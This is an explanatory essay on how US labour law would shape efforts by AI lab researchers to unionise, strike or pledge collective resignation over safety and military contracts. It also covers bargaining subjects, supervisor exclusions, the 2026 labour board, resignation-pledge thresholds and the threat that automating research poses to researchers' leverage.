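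Alexander supports a global pause in AI development, but he objects to campaigners who mainly urge people to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. A union would let researchers keep their jobs and still refuse some of the work.

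Very few Americans in jobs similar to AI research belong to a union. Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, puts union membership at 6 percent in the private sector and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services (Andrias, 2026, *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*). She mainly blames the law. Many people instead blame the culture of the technology industry, where well-paid staff identify with the company's mission. Andrias points out that the same culture can lead to protest, because people who believed their work would benefit society feel betrayed when it is used for drone targeting.

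### What an American lab would have to discuss

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these subjects mandatory and other lawful subjects permissive. Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* traces this distinction to the Supreme Court's 1958 *Borg-Warner* decision. Either side may raise a permissive subject, but neither may make an agreement conditional on it, even in good faith.

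In that case, Borg-Warner refused to sign a contract unless the union agreed to let all employees vote on the company's final offer before any strike. The Court held that the vote was the union's own business, so the company could not insist on it. The same rule would prevent a union of AI researchers from refusing to sign a pay deal until their lab cancelled a military contract, and the act would not protect a strike to force the cancellation.

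Researchers could get further by asking for changes to their own jobs. Steinhorn suggests that a union could demand checks on how a lab divides its computing power, an idea from the AI forecaster Eli Lifland. A lab could refuse to discuss this, but it would have to discuss some related demands:

| Demand | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Cancel a military contract | Permissive |
| Let outsiders verify how the lab uses its computing power | Permissive |
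| Let employees decline military projects without punishment | Probably mandatory, because it concerns assignments and discipline |
| Dismiss employees only for just cause, with an appeal to an arbitrator | Mandatory |
| Let shares vest early when the company lays someone off | Probably mandatory, because shares are part of pay |

Just-cause clauses are common in American union contracts and could be useful to AI researchers. Most American employees lack this protection, so their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. If a just-cause clause had covered the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, the company would have had to prove their misconduct to an arbitrator. The clause would make it less risky for researchers to warn colleagues about a model, though it would not stop OpenAI from training it.

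A lab could also voluntarily agree to a term on a permissive subject, perhaps to keep its researchers. American courts enforce collective agreements, so such a term would be stronger than the AI principles that Google wrote and later changed on its own. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that an employer does not commit an unfair labour practice by breaking a permissive term, so the union has to sue for breach of contract or go to arbitration. It may also have to win the term again when the contract expires.

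The law is less settled when a lab wants to replace researchers with AI. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a company dismissed its maintenance staff and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same factory for less money. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court required bargaining over a decision that eliminates jobs only if the benefit of bargaining to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

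A lab that used AI to run the same experiments with half the staff would resemble the employer in Fibreboard, while one that used AI to start a kind of research no human could do would have a good argument that it was changing its business. Most labs would probably claim to be starting new research while also saving money, and the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the act, has not decided such a case. Even a lab that won would normally have to bargain over the effects on its staff.

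### Many senior researchers may have no right to bargain

The act excludes supervisors, who are people with authority to use independent judgment in tasks such as hiring, dismissing, disciplining or responsibly directing other employees. Job title alone doesn't determine who is a supervisor. A "team lead" who suggests experiments to two colleagues may still be an employee under the act, while one who decides their bonuses is probably a supervisor.

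The courts also exclude managerial employees, who make or carry out company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the professors at Yeshiva University in New York were managers because they controlled the curriculum, grading and much of admissions. The Court compared this to deciding what a factory makes, on what terms it sells and to whom. The university therefore did not have to bargain with the professors' union.

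The more say researchers already have over a lab's direction, the weaker their right to bargain. A lab that lets its scientists choose research projects and vote on releases could argue that they are managers. But the Court said that professionals do not become managers just by using their expertise on projects that the employer assigns. Most researchers who train or test models would probably still have the right to bargain, especially at companies where executives decide what to release.

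The exclusions could leave out the researchers with the most influence. Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI's rebellion phase* that any deal the labs make with the government or one another may have to satisfy "a small cadre of elite AI researchers". Some of these researchers probably lead large teams. They could still support a union from outside or threaten to leave, but the act would not protect them if the company fired them for it.

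Researchers would not have to join a union dominated by other staff. The National Labor Relations Board cannot put professional employees in a bargaining unit with nonprofessionals unless most of the professionals vote for it. A small unit of researchers would be easier to organise, but a larger one that included the engineers who keep the models running could do more damage in a strike.

### Strikes and permanent replacements

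An American employer may not dismiss workers for a lawful strike, but it may hire permanent replacements for them. This distinction comes from *Mackay Radio*, a 1938 Supreme Court case about telegraph operators in San Francisco. The company had brought in operators from other cities to work during a strike, and the Court said the company did not have to send them home afterwards to make room for the strikers. Strikers who have been permanently replaced must normally wait for a vacancy.

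The rule covers strikes over pay and other economic demands. If workers strike because the employer has broken labour law, for example by dismissing an organiser, they are entitled to their jobs back when the strike ends. A union therefore has good reason to document violations before it calls a strike.

Permanent replacement is a smaller threat to researchers than it was to telegraph operators. A lab might need months to find people who could do a specialised researcher's job, and those people might not want to cross a picket line. The threat is greater for less specialised staff and for anyone whose visa depends on the job.

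The secret "research strike" that DeepMind staff have considered would be a bad choice in the United States. Workers who accept their pay while deliberately doing only part of the job lose the act's protection, so the lab could dismiss them. They would be safer if they openly stopped all work over their own working conditions.

### Joint action without a union

The act gives employees some rights even if they have no union. It protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which generally means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions. On a very cold morning in January 1959, seven workers walked out of an unheated machine shop in Baltimore, and their employer dismissed them. The Supreme Court held in 1962 that the act protected the walkout, although the workers had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving.

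The law may not protect workers who criticise their employer's product. In 1953, the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of ten technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it.

A letter from AI researchers could fall on either side of this line. If they wrote that a model was too dangerous for the public, they would resemble the technicians in Charlotte. If they wrote that managers were making them sign safety reports they thought were false, and punishing people who refused, they would be complaining about their own working conditions. Both letters might be based on much the same facts. Researchers should not invent a workplace grievance, but if they have a real one, it would be wise to include it.

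The protection is also weak in practice. When an employer illegally dismisses someone, the board can order it to rehire them and pay their lost wages, minus what they earned elsewhere. A researcher who found an equally good job within a week might receive little beyond compensation for lost shares. Andrias calls the penalties "so weak that they are nearly nonexistent".

Employees need less protection when their company is afraid to lose them. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe how staff did this without a union. But a junior researcher who followed their example could not count on the same treatment.

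American law makes it difficult for an AI lab to set up a council for its staff. In the 1930s, companies set up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones, and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 banned employers from dominating or funding organisations that deal with them on behalf of employees over working conditions. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied the ban to Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer that had set up committees of managers and workers to discuss matters such as absences and pay. A German-style works council that an AI lab created and paid for would probably be illegal too.

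A council that discussed only products might be legal, because the ban concerns subjects such as pay, hours, grievances and working conditions. A staff panel that advised on model releases or military contracts could fall outside it. Alex Turner, for example, proposed a panel at Google to advise on contracts. The lab would have to keep such a panel from discussing working conditions, and could ignore or abolish it. Staff could get more independence by setting up and funding their own association.

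### The labour board in late 2026

The board's powers are of little use when it lacks the quorum it needs to decide cases. After President Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, the board went 345 days without a quorum, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. Two Republican appointees restored the quorum in January 2026, but by custom the board overturns important precedents only with three votes. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, giving the party a three-to-one majority, according to Troutman's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026).

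On 26 August the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the new majority to reverse several decisions made under Joe Biden. According to the law firm Benesch, one is a 2023 decision that stops employers from offering severance agreements in which staff broadly give up their rights through confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses. AI companies have already shown an interest in such clauses. Carey also wants employers to be allowed to hold compulsory anti-union meetings again.

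The NLRB majority overturned a precedent for the first time on 23 September, ending rules that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports. The decision rested on procedural findings, so the board's view of the underlying issue remains uncertain, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*. More reversals are likely, but the board has to wait for suitable cases. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* predicts that the reversals will come unevenly over 12 to 24 months.

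Courts are also weakening the board's rules. The board's 2023 *Cemex* decision let it order an employer to bargain if the employer broke the law during a union election campaign seriously enough to spoil the vote. The board used this power against the owner of a Kentucky bourbon distillery after a union lost the election there. A federal appeals court threw out the order and rejected *Cemex*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB’s Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*. That court's rulings do not bind courts in California, but the board's new majority may abandon *Cemex* everywhere.

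Delay may be a bigger problem for AI researchers than any of these rules. *Disorganized Labor Law* (Oswalt, 2025) cites a Dollar General store in Connecticut whose employees voted 4 to 2 for a union. The company fought the result for 28 months, enough time for an AI lab to release several generations of models. Technology workers at *The New York Times* voted for a union in March 2022 and reached their first contract in December 2024.

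Congress may shorten the wait. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act with votes from both parties. Troutman explains that employers would have to start bargaining within 10 days of a newly certified union's request. After 90 days, either side could take its complaints to a federal mediator, and if mediation failed, an arbitrator would set the terms. The bill's prospects in the Senate are uncertain. The bill would speed up a contract on pay and dismissals, but these provisions would not make military contracts or model releases mandatory subjects of bargaining.

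### A pledge to resign together

Researchers can resign without the board's approval, but most will not want to go first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the number of people who join a collective action can depend on the few willing to act alone. His main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to resignations.

Suppose a lab with 100 researchers drops a safety test that it had promised to run. All 100 object, but they differ in how many colleagues they need to see leave before they will leave too:

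| Researchers | Colleagues who must leave first | Total departures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 |

Ten people resign, which persuades another 20 to resign. Seeing 30 people leave persuades 30 more, and seeing 60 leave persuades everyone still at the lab.

Now suppose that five of the first ten lose their nerve and decide to wait until ten others have resigned. The other five resign and nobody follows, so the lab loses 5 researchers instead of 100, although 95 of the 100 have the same views as before. Managers would reasonably conclude that hardly anyone cared much about the test.

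A conditional resignation pledge can fix this. Each signatory promises to leave if the lab drops the test, but the promise binds only if at least 30 people sign. The five who would leave alone, the five who lost their nerve and the original group of 20 can all sign, because none of them needs more than ten colleagues to leave too and the pledge guarantees 29. Their 30 signatures make the pledge binding. If the lab drops the test, these 30 leave together, the next 30 follow, and then the remaining 40.

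Ideally nobody has to leave, because managers know what they would lose before they decide. So the pledge has to exist before the lab crosses the line, and managers need to know how many people have signed, but not their names. A lawyer or another outsider could keep the list and announce only the total. Software could do some of this too. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, uses encryption to keep reports secret until several people have named the same person.

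### Shares, visas and vague promises

The pledge in this example needs 30 signatures, and exactly 30 people are willing to sign. If five of them decide not to risk shares that vest in six months, only 25 people sign and the pledge does not bind. The only people who leave are then the five who would have left without it.

The organisers could lower the requirement to 20 signatures. The 25 would then leave together, but the resignations would stop there because the next group is waiting for 30 departures. Lowering the requirement makes a pledge more likely to take effect but less threatening if it does. The organisers have to guess how many colleagues would follow through, and people tend to sound more willing to resign in conversation than they are when a lot of money is at stake.

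Donors could set up a fund to replace some of the pay researchers would lose during a strike, though it could hardly match the value of a senior researcher's shares at a successful lab. A union could also bargain for shares to keep vesting during a strike, or for members to receive more of their pay in cash. OpenAI's staff had an easier choice when they threatened to quit in 2023, because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

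Researchers on temporary work visas have less time to find another job if they resign. Someone with an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A non-profit laboratory could promise to sponsor people who resign, but it would have to give them real work, and dozens might arrive in the same week. A pledge to resign could also exempt visa holders or let them take a smaller step, such as publicly asking for reassignment.

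A pledge to leave has to state clearly what would trigger it. If researchers promise to leave when their company "stops taking safety seriously", they will probably disagree about whether it has. They could instead promise to leave if it releases a model without publishing the results of specified tests. This is easy to check, but the company could run the tests badly, call the release a "preview" or do something equally dangerous that the pledge does not mention. The signatories could let an independent panel decide, but they would still have to agree on its members and trust its judgment.

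A pledge to resign is also hard to time. Few people would give up millions of dollars over one worrying test result. But if the trigger is something the company would do only in an emergency, the resignations may come too late to matter. A pledge might work better if it started with smaller steps, such as a public statement and a refusal to do certain tasks.

Signing may be risky, because federal labour law might protect a pledge about a product no more than it protected the leaflets in Charlotte. A lab could then try to dismiss the signatories before they became numerous. No court would force signatories to resign as promised, so a pledge depends on their caring about their reputation among colleagues. That reputation matters a good deal in a small field where many people know each other.

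A union gives staff more options than a resignation pledge, which they can use only once. Union members can refuse to work, come back and negotiate again. The labour lawyer Matt Bruenig is fairly optimistic about unionising, and has persuaded at least one advocate of a resignation pledge that a union is possible. Staff could also combine the two by using a pledge to show that they are willing to act, and demanding union recognition in exchange for withdrawing it.

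### Would the staff choose caution?

A union pursues what its members want, and AI researchers may want to develop AI faster. A participant in the discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* warned that unions and workers may not care as much about safety as managers do. Employees who own shares gain when the company releases a successful product. They would also have more to lose personally from a delay than a manager who is already rich.

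Shares do not give staff much control. Steinhorn reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, arranged for its seven founders to hold 50.1 percent of the votes between them. Staff could therefore own much of the company's value and still lose every shareholder vote to the founders.

A contributor to *Unions for AI safety?* knew of no union that had prioritised speeding up a technology. France's CGT, whose members' jobs depended on nuclear power, came close. AI researchers can find other work more easily than those members could, and some say publicly that their own product could kill them, which few reactor operators believed about reactors. But nobody has held a secret ballot of a whole lab's staff on whether it should slow down, so the majority's view is unknown.

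Cautious researchers may also move to a lab they consider safer. According to the same discussion, this would leave fewer people at the other companies to support a safety-minded union there. The union would then be strongest where managers already agreed with it. A pledge across several labs would help, because someone who changed employer could remain a signatory.

Labs could also avoid hiring people who seem likely to slow them down. American law forbids employers from rejecting applicants because they support a union, though violations are hard to prove. Rejecting someone because they consider the company's product too dangerous is generally legal. Labs need safety researchers, so they cannot screen out everyone who worries about AI, but they could be choosier about whom they put in charge of important projects.

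### Unions and innovation

Some evidence suggests that unions reduce innovation. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian, 2017) compared American companies where a union narrowly won an election with companies where it narrowly lost. The two groups should otherwise be similar, since a few votes could have changed the result. Three years after a union victory, companies had 8.7 percent fewer patents, and the quality of their patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, was 12.5 percent lower.

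The researchers found that unionised companies spent less on research, their inventors became less productive and some innovative inventors left. Companies also moved research away from states where unions had won.

This method is much better than simply comparing unionised companies with others, but it is less informative about AI labs. Most of the unions did not represent research scientists, and they bargained over pay and jobs. Close elections are also unusual, and a union that wins by two votes may behave differently from one that nearly everybody supports. AI labs can also make great progress without patenting much of it.

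People who want AI development to slow down might welcome a decline of about 9 percent, although it would be small compared with the speed of recent progress. Which research a lab cut would matter more. If owners reacted to a union by cutting safety research, or if the most capable safety researchers left, the lab could become slower and more dangerous. A union could try to prevent this by asking for a minimum safety research budget, but that would be a permissive subject.

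### What competitors would do

If one lab's staff refuse a project, customers and investors can go to another lab. This happened after Google left Maven, and Alexander hopes unions at several companies could solve the problem together. The July 2026 petition showed that staff at competing labs can at least agree on a statement. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that such strong agreement was striking in an industry with "many bitter rivalries".

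Workers may have a legal advantage over their employers in coordinating across labs. Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, but it largely exempts unions that act on their own in their members' interests. Researchers at three labs could therefore ask for the same contract terms and strike on the same day. The exemption is less certain if the unions join with the companies to limit what the industry sells, or if their demands have little to do with working conditions.

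AI researchers would have to direct each strike at their own employer. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union, to protest its invasion of Afghanistan. Two years later the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal secondary boycott because it hurt companies the dockworkers had no dispute with, and that their political motive was no defence. Staff at one lab therefore could not safely strike to punish a supplier for serving another lab.

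Andrias points out that American employers have to bargain only with their own employees. An industry-wide agreement like the screenwriters' would need the labs' consent. Even an agreement covering every American lab would not bind Chinese ones. Unions could ask for terms that apply only while foreign competitors accept similar limits, but a government would have to negotiate and verify those limits.

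Partial coordination can still be useful. If staff at the three leading labs refused to automate a particular kind of weapon, a customer might still find another supplier, but it would get a weaker model and wait longer. Delaying a general capability, such as AI that improves itself, by a few months might achieve little unless someone used the time to make it safer.

### When AI does the research

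AI researchers have leverage because their skills are scarce, but they are trying to build machines with the same skills. If they succeed in automating their own work, Garrison Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), "your leverage goes away first, then ours". In May 2026 Lovely noted growing talk that AI could fully automate AI research within the year, though he expected it to take longer.

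Researchers at the leading AI labs are still in great demand, but their position could change quickly. Other technology workers already have less power than they did a few years ago, and Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) attributes this especially to AI. A lab could weaken a strike without replacing every researcher. If AI could run the experiments for a month, managers could wait for the strikers to come back.

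For a while, automation might increase the bargaining power of the researchers who remain. When AI does most of the research, the few people who choose its goals, check its results and control its access to computers may be even harder to replace. But an employer could more easily pay off a small group, and many of its members would probably be supervisors or managers without a legal right to organise.

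Lovely doubts that researchers could turn their employers away from automating research, which is what the companies most want to do. He thinks researchers have more influence over particular contracts, such as those with the Pentagon. If he is right, staff should use their power while they have it to win rights that do not depend on their being hard to replace.

Other unions have won such rights before machines arrived. The hotel and casino workers' union in Las Vegas negotiated extra severance pay for people who lose their jobs to technology, and the International Longshoremen's Association won a ban on fully automated equipment in its ports contract. Both terms protect jobs, and a similar clause at an AI lab could require a named human researcher to approve important experiments run by AI. The union could present this as preserving its members' work, which would make it more likely to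 count as a mandatory subject of bargaining. The clause would also keep someone in the lab who could refuse to approve an experiment.

Such a clause would last only as long as the contract, often about three years, and a lab that no longer needed its researchers would have little reason to renew it. The union would also have to win recognition and a first contract before its members became replaceable. If that process moved at the speed of the cases at Dollar General and *The New York Times*, researchers who started it in December 2026 would not have a contract until 2029.
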